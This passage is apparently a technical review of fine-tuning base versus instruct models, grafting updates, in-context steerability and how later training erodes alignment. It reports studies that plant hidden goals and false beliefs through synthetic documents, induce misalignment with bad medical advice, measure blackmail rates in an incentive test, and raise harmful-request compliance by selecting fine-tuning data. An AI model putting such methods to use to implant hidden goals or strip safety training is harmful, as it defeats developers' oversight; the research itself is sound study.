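Alignment researchers sometimes give a model a false belief or a hidden goal to study its effects. They write many synthetic documents that take the belief for granted, then train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compared training the instruct model on such documents with grafting an update from the base model. Their documents described four hidden behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare, and mentioned invented companies and people.

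Both methods trained Qwen3-14B to treat the invented entities in the documents as real. It gave them a 95% chance of being real after direct training and 98% after grafting. But direct training also raised the probability it gave to made-up entities that the documents never mentioned. The gap between the probabilities for real entities and for these made-up ones fell from 87 points to 31 after direct training, but only to 70 after grafting.

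Grafting produced weaker hidden behaviours than direct training did. A judge model scored how strongly each model showed its hidden behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B models averaged 74.6 out of 100 after direct training and 42.5 after grafting. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-14B models, which averaged 60.9 after direct training and 53.6 after grafting.

A stronger effect on behaviour might cause more damage elsewhere, so direct training and grafting need to be compared at equal strength. Nutter and colleagues came close to this when they taught Qwen3-14B five false facts. Directly trained models scored higher than grafted ones on belief in the facts (92.8 compared with 81.8), but their average general-ability score fell from 78.9 to 63.6, while grafting left it at 78.1. At an earlier point in direct training, when belief had reached only 84.2, general ability had already fallen to 66.3, so stronger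 learning doesn't fully explain the difference in damage.

### The same training at different stages of Olmo 3

In the experiment most relevant to the number of stages, Nutter and colleagues trained four adapters on the same animal-welfare documents, one at each of four points in the development of Olmo 3 32B, then put each adapter on the finished instruct model. The table shows the gap in belief between real and made-up entities, and how decisively the model prefers one item to another across many pairs. A fall towards zero in the second measure means the model's preferences are becoming arbitrary.

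| Checkpoint used to train the adapter | Decisiveness of preferences | Gap between real and made-up |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 61.3 | 72.1 |
| Before instruction tuning | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| After SFT, after DPO, or the finished model | 31.9 to 44.2 | 41.8 to 48.7 |

The adapter trained before instruction tuning did little harm, while the three trained later all did a lot. Most of the change had therefore happened by the end of SFT, the first instruction-tuning stage. If the model had become steadily more fragile with each stage, the adapter trained just after SFT should have done nearly as little harm as the first. The ranges are wide enough to hide a smaller trend across the later stages, and the experiment used only one behaviour.

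This result concerns damage to other abilities and is not evidence that tuned checkpoints learn less. The adapter trained on the finished model produced the behaviour more strongly than the graft, scoring 57.0 compared with 42.4.

Conversation data gave a very different result. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B directly on conversations with bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions, compared with 0.13% for the grafted version. Tripling the update raised the grafted version's rate to 15.8%, so the base model had learned the tendency but the graft transferred it weakly. The researchers saw this mismatch only with chat data, which is odd because the general instructions of Wu and colleagues transferred well at normal strength.

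Grafting can also transfer the effects of alignment training. Nutter and colleagues used two versions of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Before instruction tuning, its developers had trained one on documents about good values and the other on ordinary text alone. After SFT, in a test that gives the model an incentive to blackmail, the first version did so 31.5% of the time and the second 37%. When the researchers grafted the effect of the documents onto the second version after SFT, its rate fell to 1.2%. The graft also lowered the measure of how decisive that version's preferences were, from 62 to 54.

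### Evidence for starting from the instruct model

Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, a large scientific model, by training an existing model on 5 trillion more tokens, about half of them scientific. It first had to choose between the base and instruct versions of that model. *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report, describes a small-model trial in which the developers fine-tuned a base model and an instruct model, either straight away or after further pretraining. Starting from the instruct model gave better results on coding and about the same results elsewhere.

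The developers suggest that post-training sometimes adds a new skill and sometimes only brings out what pretraining had already taught. Starting from an instruct model would help when post-training had added a relevant skill, as they guess it did for coding, and would make little difference otherwise. The instruct model would do better because it started with more skill, not because it adapted more easily.

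They also checked whether starting from the instruct model left too little variety for RL. On a set of mathematics prompts, token entropy was 0.15 for the instruct model after further pretraining and fine-tuning, and 0.19 for the fine-tuned base model. They judged from experience that adjusting the RL settings could usually make up for a difference this size.

Every version in this trial was fine-tuned at the end, which may explain why starting from the instruct model worked so much better here than in the drilling experiment. Guerra and colleagues tested training on raw text with no later stage to restore the model's tendency to answer questions. A developer who already plans another round of SFT may therefore have less reason to avoid training the instruct model on raw text.

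*Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from medical question answering in French. It compares further pretraining, SFT and a combination of the two across three model families and three types of starting checkpoint, to separate the effect of adaptation from the choice of model. On multiple-choice questions, the combination most often scored best, but its lead over SFT alone was small and often not statistically significant. For longer answers, further pretraining increased the overlap with reference answers, while SFT often made the writing worse. Judge models preferred instruction tuning and the combined method.

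These findings are more relevant to how to train than to which model to start from, but they support the idea that raw text and example answers affect a model differently. They also show that the ranking can change with the measure. A longer answer can match more of the reference wording without being the one a judge prefers.

An earlier French study, *Medical Knowledge Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025), reports notable improvements from adapting general models, with a success rate of 87%, but limited benefits for models that already had medical knowledge. Those models probably had less left to learn, though a loss of plasticity is also a possible explanation.

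### Interference during training

A successful graft shows that the instruct model's weights can hold the new knowledge without losing much else. If training the instruct model directly produces a worse model, the problem must be in the training process rather than a lack of capacity.

A small experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this. They trained the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 medical reasoning examples, then added each resulting update to both versions. The table gives average scores on five sets of medical questions.

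| Update | Added to the base model | Added to the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 32.2 |
| Learned on the base model | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| Learned on the instruct model | 29.2 | 31.4 |

The update from the base model improved both models, while the update from the instruct model made both worse. If the instruct model had learned something useful that merely clashed with its own alignment training, its update should have helped the base model. The result suggests that the instruct model learned a worse update. But the differences are small, and a one-billion-parameter model does little better than guessing on many of these questions.

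In the training curves for Qwen3-8B, the instruct model's loss at the first step was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. By the end of training, 61 steps later, its loss was only 2.4% higher. Wu and colleagues interpret this pattern as resistance from the model's instruction tuning. However, the instruct model reduced its loss by more than the base model did, so it wasn't slow to learn in any simple sense.

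A more specific explanation is that an instruct model strongly favors certain ways of wording an answer. Examples written in another style produce a high loss even when their content is not new to the model, so early training goes into changing its wording. The base model needs less of this correction because it assigns reasonable probability to many styles. GIFT's success fits this explanation, since the method reduces the influence of wording to which the instruct model assigns low probability. The harm from raw documents also fits, since they are even further from an instruct model's usual answers.

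A developer could test this by having the instruct model rewrite the training answers in its own words and checking that the content stays the same. If direct tuning then did as well as grafting, wording would be the main cause of grafting's advantage. If grafting still did better, the alignment stages must have made the weights themselves harder to train.

### How much of the damage comes from the learning rate

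Some of the largest losses from direct tuning may be due to poor settings. Ruan and colleagues trained every model and method at a learning rate of 0.0002. They used batches of 256 examples, so one pass through their 2,000 mathematics solutions took only about eight updates. Those updates cut Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 41.3 to 21.2. A lower rate would be the first thing to try after such an abrupt fall. They also note that the way they sampled answers in their tests made changes in the models more visible.

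Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability, though it didn't always eliminate it, while keeping similar performance in the new domain. They also tried LoRA, averaging models, a penalty on weight changes and their own way of reweighting tokens. Their reweighting gave the best balance, but every method involved some trade-off.

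The right learning rate depends on what the developer wants. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher rates could improve the gain on a new task but caused large drops in earlier abilities. Comparing rates only on the new task would favour a high one, and using only general benchmarks would favour one so low that the model learns almost nothing.

The learning rate doesn't fully explain grafting's advantage. Wu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA updates at ranks from 4 to 512. They tried four learning rates and reported each method's best result, and grafting beat direct tuning at every rank. At larger ranks, which let the update change the model in more directions, direct tuning got worse while grafting improved.

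Nutter and colleagues found a similar limit in an extreme case. They instruction-tuned a version of Qwen3-14B themselves, then trained it directly on the animal-welfare documents. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 3%, while a grafted version still scored 65%. Lower learning rates reduced the drop but also weakened the behaviour the training was meant to teach.

The drilling experiment separates the effect of an update's size from the effect of training it on a base or an instruct model. Weakening the adapters after training reduced the damage to both instruct models, much as a lower learning rate might. But adapters trained on the base models still did better on average across the reduced strengths.

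A fair comparison would need a separate learning-rate search for each starting point and a plot of the new-task score against the loss of earlier abilities. One starting point would be clearly better only if it lost less at every new-task score. The false-facts experiment comes closest, because it compares damage at nearly equal levels of belief in the false facts, but it tests only one model on one kind of data.

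### Which starting point each study favours

In the table, "base, then graft" includes RE-Adapt, which scales both updates before combining them.

| Study | Data | Starting point favoured | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and Van Durme | Raw news articles | Base, then graft | Less forgetting, and possibly weaker instruction tuning |
| Wu and colleagues | General instructions, mathematics, code and medicine | Base, then graft, in most models | Less interference with existing abilities |
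| Wu and colleagues | Chart questions | Nearly equal, with grafting ahead in three of four models | The test closely matches the training data |
| Guerra and colleagues | Raw drilling reports | Base, then graft at reduced strength | Raw text disrupts the habit of answering questions |
| Ruan and colleagues | Mathematics solutions and medical exam questions | Base with weighted tokens, then graft | Less training on unlikely wording; the fixed learning rate may exaggerate the gap |
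| Nutter and colleagues | Synthetic documents | Base to limit damage, instruct for stronger behaviour | Direct training disturbs what instruction tuning taught |
| Nutter and colleagues | Conversations with bad advice | Instruct, for a stronger effect | The update from the base model transfers weakly |
| *Intern-S1* | Scientific text, then fine-tuning | Equal, with instruct ahead on coding | A head start in coding, and later fine-tuning that may repair damage |

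## Adapting a tuned model through its prompt

Fine-tuning and grafting change a model's weights, but most people who use a language model adapt it only by putting instructions or solved examples in the prompt. Learning from such examples is called in-context learning. A few-shot prompt contains a few examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

In-context learning depends on how a model's existing weights process the prompt, not on plasticity, which is how well further training can improve those weights. An alignment stage could therefore damage one without affecting the other, so the two need separate tests.

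### Mixing base and instruct weights

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* whether weaker instruction tuning would leave a model better at few-shot tasks. Developers rarely publish checkpoints from the middle of instruction tuning, so İrsoy's team instead averaged the weights of finished base and instruct models, much as Runze Liu and colleagues did to repair EvoLM-4B. They varied the instruct model's share, $\lambda$, from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the instruct model) in steps of one eighth. This method, called partial adaptation, comes from Fleshman and Van Durme's work on RE-Adapt. İrsoy's team tested 18 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families on 21 datasets, with 1 to 20 examples in each prompt. The table shows six of the models, and its last column compares the best mixture with the instruct model on AlpacaEval 2, the test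 of instruction following.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best $\lambda$ | Change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
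| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | Not tested |

The full instruct model was never the best of the nine versions. For 11 of the 18 models, the best $\lambda$ was 4/8 or 5/8. The best mixture beat the instruct model by 0.4 to 5.3 points and beat the better of the two original models by 1.3 points on average. These gains are slightly inflated because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best mixture on the same tests they used to report its results.

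Instruction following got worse in every best mixture tested, but a developer can often avoid most of that loss by choosing a higher $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 5/8, Llama-2 70B kept at least 99% of its AlpacaEval win rate and did 5.9% better than the instruct model on the few-shot tasks.

The instruct model beat the base model in nine of the 18 pairs and lost in the other nine, so the results don't show that instruction tuning generally harms few-shot performance. Format may also explain some of the harm. İrsoy and colleagues used plain question-and-answer prompts without the chat markers that instruct models normally receive, and on many of the tasks a short, exact answer scores better than a conversational one. They also ran no zero-shot tests, so their scores combine what a model could already do with what it learned from the examples.

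### Reminding a model and redirecting it

Examples in a prompt can show a model which of its existing skills to use, as when a few translated sentences make it clear that the task is translation. They can also give it information that goes against its usual answers, such as one person's past survey responses. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to use such information in-context steerability, and found that instruct models lose mainly this ability.

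The study compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks that required steering, the instruct version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, it was more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two. Unfamiliar formatting can't easily explain this difference, because each instruct model was tested with three prompt formats, two of them in chat style, and its best result was used.

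The drops can be small. Gemma's base model predicted an individual's answers to the World Values Survey with 42.1% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the instruct model.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Sorensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on sequences of examples, where each sequence came from one source, such as a single person's opinions. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models were as accurate as the base models in ten of 15 comparisons, better in three and worse in two. However, these models had not been through ordinary instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show that a chat assistant could keep the same flexibility.

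### Training a model towards one point of view

Released instruct models differ from their base models in too many ways to show what causes the loss, so Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the training themselves. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six such pairs of values, making 12 runs per setting. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

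The researchers used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on the favoured answers, and DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini on pairs of answers. They also trained Llama-3.1 against a learned reward model, using a simplified form of RL from human feedback (RLHF). Because each question had only two allowed answers, they could calculate the expected reward exactly without sampling responses.

For DPO and RLHF, they varied the strength of training, $\beta$, which is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in the DPO loss given earlier. In theory, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of choosing the favoured answer by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two answers. If the base model is evenly split and $\Delta$ is 0.1, a strength of 5 raises the favoured answer's probability to 62%, and a strength of 50 raises it to 99%.

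Each checkpoint was then tested in three ways. The first test used a neutral question to find the model's default answer. The second used prompts telling the model to answer according to one side's values and then the other's, and a question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. The third used a prompt that described a set of values and asked which answer matched them, to see whether the model could still recognise the match. The models also answered in their own words, and a judge model scored how well they followed each instruction from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

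| Training | Strength | Trained side chosen by default | Questions still steerable | Steering score in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Llama-3.1 | | 50% | 88% | 6.28 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1 | Three epochs | 100% | 0.9% | 5.85 |
| RLHF, Llama-3.1 | 10 | 57% | Lower than before training | 4.31 |
| RLHF, Llama-3.1 | 20 | 69% | Lower than before training | 4.56 |
| RLHF, Llama-3.1 | 1,000 | 92% | Lower, after a faster fall | 5.38 |
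| DPO, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Over 80% | Not reported |
| DPO, GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | Nearly 100% | Under 25% | Not reported |

The DPO rows show that a model can have a strong default without losing steerability. At both strengths the model almost always chose the trained side unless told otherwise, but at the lower strength it could still take the other side on request. Dierking and colleagues call the strong default "default collapse". A developer may want a firm default, so the loss of steerability is more worrying.

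SFT removed steerability quickly. After 48 single-question updates, Llama-3.1 could still follow both instructions on only 27% of questions. The loss was just as severe on work and family questions, which were not in the training data. Disagreement among the simulated people who supplied the preferences did little to prevent default collapse unless they were almost evenly divided. At the highest RLHF strength, the model chose the trained side 93% of the time when a quarter of the preferences went the other way, about as often as when none did. With a 55–45 split, it chose that side 70% of the time.

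The multiple-choice scores overstate the loss of adaptability. When the SFT models had to argue for the opposing side in their own words, their score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral. The RLHF models did worse on this test after weak training than after strong training, so the loss doesn't always grow with training strength. The RLHF multiple-choice results are also less reliable, because the trained models gave the two answer letters only 13% to 41% of the next-token probability on average.

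Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise the matching answer, which suggests that it was not just refusing to give that answer. In a smaller experiment with survey questions, however, steerability fell from 46% to 31% after SFT towards one political group's answers, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

These runs trained on a single narrow set of one-sided answers, which is much harsher than a normal alignment stage. They varied the strength of one stage, not the number of stages.

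### Why examples can stop helping

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, worked out how this kind of damage can arise in a simple model with one attention layer. Each task is to predict a number $y = \theta^\top x$ plus noise, where the vector $\theta$ differs for every task. Pretraining on many tasks teaches the model to infer $\theta$ from the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning then teaches it one task with no examples in the prompt.

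An attention layer's query-key matrix determines how much each example counts, and its value matrix determines what each example contributes. The table gives the average squared error on the fine-tuned task, calculated from their formulas with five inputs, a noise variance of 0.1 and a signal variance of 1. The lowest possible error is 0.1.

| Model | No examples | Very many examples |
|---|---|---|
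| Pretrained | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tuned, value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The pretrained model does the task better with examples in its prompt than without them, and fine-tuning all the weights reverses this. The tuned model stores the one task in its value matrix and stops comparing the question with the examples. It then averages its output over everything in the prompt, so each added example moves the output further from the correct answer it gives with no examples. Freezing the query-key matrix during fine-tuning prevents most of this loss.

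They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions. Updating all the attention weights raised accuracy with no examples in the prompt but lowered it with seven. Updating only the value matrices gave about the same zero-shot accuracy and preserved few-shot accuracy. Adding few-shot prompts to the fine-tuning improved few-shot accuracy on the humanities but lowered it on science and mathematics.

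### A check on mathematics and medical calculations

Instruct models can gain more than base models from examples in the prompt, which is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning generally weakens in-context learning. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Without examples, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the instruct version about 58%. With eight examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. The examples raised the instruct model's score by about 33 points and the base model's by less than five.

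The instruct model had far more room to improve, so this doesn't show that it learns better from examples. Its zero-shot score is also suspiciously low for such easy problems, perhaps because of the prompt or the required answer format. The examples still clearly helped it. Sorensen and colleagues' distinction would predict this, since the examples only had to bring out a skill the model already had.

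The comparison also favours the base models in one respect. Munjal and colleagues started each of a base model's attempts from a different likely first word, but sampled the instruct models' attempts at random. A confident instruct model often repeats itself under random sampling, which lowers its score when only the best of 20 attempts counts.

On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base version outscored the instruct version in six of eight pairs when the prompt contained no examples. The two largest gaps, 33 points for Llama3-3B and 23 for SmolLM-3B, are doubtful because the two base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories despite coming from different developers. This looks like an error in the table. In the other six pairs, results ranged from a 12-point lead for the base model to a 5-point lead for the instruct model. On Math-500, the choice of grading program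 mattered about as much as the choice of model. The base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points with one grader and 0.8 with another.

The advantage of base models therefore doesn't extend reliably to mathematics or medical calculation. The evidence that tuning makes models harder to adapt through prompts is stronger on tasks where the prompt has to override the model's usual answer.

### Prompt-based adaptation and plasticity

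*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking the two abilities. Its method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates RL with automatic prompt editing. Every six RL steps, a second model reads some of the attempts and revises the prompts to prevent the mistakes it finds. Because the prompts hold some of what the model needs for the task, less has to be stored in the weights, and the model usually stays closer to its starting point.

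The plasticity test started with models trained on mathematics or physics, using either ordinary RL or Fast-Slow Training. Every model then received the same ordinary RL on a new task, writing a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. After ordinary RL on mathematics, accuracy on the new task dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, the model learned the new task almost as well as one with no earlier RL. The difference was smaller after physics, where the final scores were 19.9% and 24.2%.

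This is direct evidence that one RL stage can make the next less effective, but the new task may exaggerate the effect. Qwen3-8B, the model used for physics, solves only about 2.6% of these problems before any training. If each attempt is scored as right or wrong, about 81% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success and so provide no training signal. A model that starts slightly worse could get almost no signal from RL.

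In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on this search task, then on predicting the output of computer programs, then on physics. With ordinary RL, the model stalled on the second task and scored 20.4% on it at the end of the run. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task raised that score to 34.2%, and Fast-Slow Training raised it to 40.6%. A better prompt evidently helped, but the model received more RL after each change of prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the prompt alone.

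None of these studies measures the loss of both abilities, adapting through the prompt and adapting through further training, across the same checkpoints, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other. There is also reason to expect that a model can lose one and keep the other. Full fine-tuning of the one-layer model makes examples in its prompt useless, but retraining it for a different task would be easy because its zero-shot prediction is a linear function of the input, so gradient descent only has to solve an ordinary linear regression.

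Dierking and colleagues' Llama-3.1 models are a more realistic example. After SFT had reduced steerability to 0.9%, they trained the models to recognise which answer matched which values. Recognition rose from 11% to 94% on new questions and steerability rose to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time. After SFT, then, the models could hardly adapt through the prompt but still learned quickly from further training. The researchers did not give the original model the same training, so SFT may still have reduced the models' plasticity.

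Mixing in base weights raised few-shot scores in İrsoy and colleagues' experiments and helped a different model, the overtrained EvoLM-4B, learn more from RL. The test suggested earlier for Tülu's public checkpoints could also help show whether a model's ability to learn from its prompt is connected to its ability to learn from further training, if each checkpoint received the same solved examples first in the prompt and then as fine-tuning data. If the two scores fell together from stage to stage, developers could use the prompt test, which takes much less compute, as an early warning that a model is becoming harder to fine-tune.

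## How easily later training overwrites alignment

Further training changed Dierking and colleagues' models quickly, so tuned models may have the opposite problem to the one considered so far. They may remain so easy to change that their alignment doesn't last.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this fragility with a property they call elasticity. A pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it (resistance), and an aligned model tends to return towards that behaviour under later training (rebound). The paper won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

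### Training as compression

A language model can compress text. If it gives a text probability $p$, a standard coding method can store the text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a text with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the average code. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a tuned model as a compressor of two datasets, a huge one from pretraining and a small one from alignment, and ask how well it still fits each one after a little training on a third.

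Their answer is that the change in fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{pre}} \approx |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{align}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of a dataset, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the distance between the model's output distribution and that dataset's. Similarly, pulling on two springs joined end to end stretches the softer one more, and the smaller dataset corresponds to the softer spring. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and alignment used 2 billion, the fit to the alignment data would change about 7,500 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data, though the theorem fixes this ratio only up to a constant factor. By the same reasoning, the fit to a larger alignment dataset would change less, which is one argument for introducing some of that data during pretraining.

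### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the probabilities of the possible responses follow the same Pareto distribution in every dataset, and that a response's probability in one dataset is unrelated to its probability in another. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. It is a demanding assumption because a Pareto distribution has a minimum value, here $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ of the average, and the proof takes $\alpha$ to be large. With $\alpha = 10$, every response in every dataset would have to be at least 90% as common as the average one, whereas in real text most possible responses never occur.

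The result disappears under the opposite assumption, that the datasets have no responses in common. New data then lower the probability of every old response by the same factor, whether the response came from pretraining or alignment and regardless of the size of its dataset. If the new data make up 1% of the total, the code for every old response becomes about 0.0145 bits longer.

The theorem also has the fit to both datasets changing in the same direction, which can't happen under its own assumptions. A model that fits the combined data perfectly has already made their total code length as short as possible. Close to a minimum, a small change leaves the total almost unchanged. If $L$ is the average code length for a dataset, then

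$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta L_{\text{pre}} + |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}| \cdot \Delta L_{\text{align}} \approx 0$$

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further training that shortens the average pretraining code by 0.001 bits must lengthen the average alignment code by 1 bit. The size of the change is still inversely related to the size of the dataset, but further training can strengthen or weaken alignment, depending on what the new data resemble.

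The theory also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets mixed together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, usually without any pretraining data, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Training forwards and backwards

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers. They saved three checkpoints during each run and collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones (backwards).

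In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when training backwards, from a later checkpoint to an earlier one, than when training forwards. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 from the third checkpoint back to the first and 0.235 from the first to the third. On safety data, the losses were almost the same, at 0.285 backwards and 0.288 forwards.

The consistency is impressive, but the two losses come from different texts. If the earlier checkpoint's responses were more predictable, any model would have a lower loss on them. A fairer comparison would subtract the loss of the model that wrote each set of responses, since training probably couldn't get much below that. Also, only going backwards returns a model to a state it has already passed through.

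### Rebound after deeper alignment

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on a smaller number of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour and had started to become harder to change.

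A model that starts with a higher score can drop further, so some of the faster decline is expected. But a higher starting score can't explain why the more deeply aligned models finished lower.

Rebound also occurs in the other direction. When the film-review models learned from negative reviews first, later training on positive ones reversed the effect in the same way, so elasticity isn't specific to good behaviour. The pattern also appeared when DPO replaced SFT in the second stage.

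The effect was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the trained behaviour faster at first and then levelled off more. The effect was also stronger in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, over a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

Both trends could have explanations other than a pull from the pretraining data. A larger model may learn more from each example, including examples that reverse its earlier training. In that case, a faster rebound would indicate high plasticity. Springer and colleagues found that a model's weights become more sensitive with longer pretraining, which could also make recently learned behaviour fragile.

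### A rebound without a memory of pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound test and derived a different formula for it. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token, their rebound term is

$$F = -s \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s) \sum_j b_j^2$$

The model gives an aligned answer with probability $s$. Here $a_i$ is the probability of aligned answer $i$ given that the model's answer is aligned, and $b_j$ is the probability of non-aligned answer $j$ given that it is not. A negative $F$ pushes the model away from alignment.

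Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and splits the other 10% evenly among ten other answers. If its aligned answer is always the same refusal, the first sum is 1 and $F$ is −0.89. If it uses ten different refusals equally often, the sum is 0.1 and $F$ is −0.08, so the push is about eleven times weaker.

Each ordinary SFT update raises the probability of the new examples and lowers the probability of the model's current outputs. The rebound term in this formula is that decrease, and it is largest when the model has concentrated its probability on a few answers. The formula has no term for the pretraining data.

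Experiments by Huang and colleagues fit the prediction about variety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four kinds of safety data, ranging from a single fixed refusal to full answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety scores, and they lost safety faster during the second stage of training than models that started it with the same score. They lost it faster even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety. A developer can therefore make alignment more durable by varying the safety examples, without using a larger dataset.

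Huang and colleagues found that models returned quickly to their starting behaviour however long the first stage had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues saw a faster fall after more alignment training. Both groups saw the return in both directions. For example, Huang and colleagues found that a little training on good advice removed most of the harmful behaviour caused by training on bad advice.

Some effect of the safety training remained even after the models' safety scores had fallen back to their original level. When Huang and colleagues trained these checkpoints on the safe answers again, the models relearned faster if their first round of safety training had been longer. In one Gemma run, the checkpoints also gave the safe answers a higher probability than the base model did. The typical probability per token was about 25% in the base model, 32% after a short first round and 35% after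 one eight times as long (average log-probabilities of −1.38, −1.15 and −1.04).

The base model hadn't been through the reversing stage, so general practice with the same kind of prompt may explain part of the first increase. The further increase after a longer first round is better evidence that the safety training left a trace. Harmful training left similar traces, so a model that behaves well again may still relearn the bad behaviour unusually fast.

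### Which examples cause the return

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of elasticity to individual training examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They suspected that an example pulls a model back towards pretraining when its answer differs greatly from what the aligned model would write. Such an example produces a large gradient.

Researchers calculated the gradient for each of 15,000 harmless instruction examples and fine-tuned two aligned models on different selections of 3,000. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

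| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left both models closer to their pretrained versions than training on examples with median gradients did. Qwen's distance from its pretrained version was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with median ones, while Llama's was 0.51 and 0.68. But Llama remained much closer to its aligned version, at a distance of 0.14, so it had moved only a small part of the way back to its pretrained version.

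Large gradients also cause large weight changes, which might do damage whatever their direction. To check this, Bach and colleagues limited gradient size in a longer test that trained Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in a row. Averaged over the four stages, harmful requests succeeded 36.7% of the time after ordinary training, 31.2% with limited gradients and 10.2% with median examples. A random selection of the same size gave 31.1%, so using less data doesn't explain most of the improvement. The content of the examples must matter as well as the size of the gradients.

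The evidence that these gradients point back towards the pretrained weights is weaker. In the last layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards them than median-sized gradients, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. There was no difference in the middle layers.

A simpler possible explanation is the format of the answers. Bach and colleagues found that many of the examples with large gradients had short target answers where the aligned model would write long ones. Learning to answer briefly could make a model more like its base version even if the pretraining data had no special influence.

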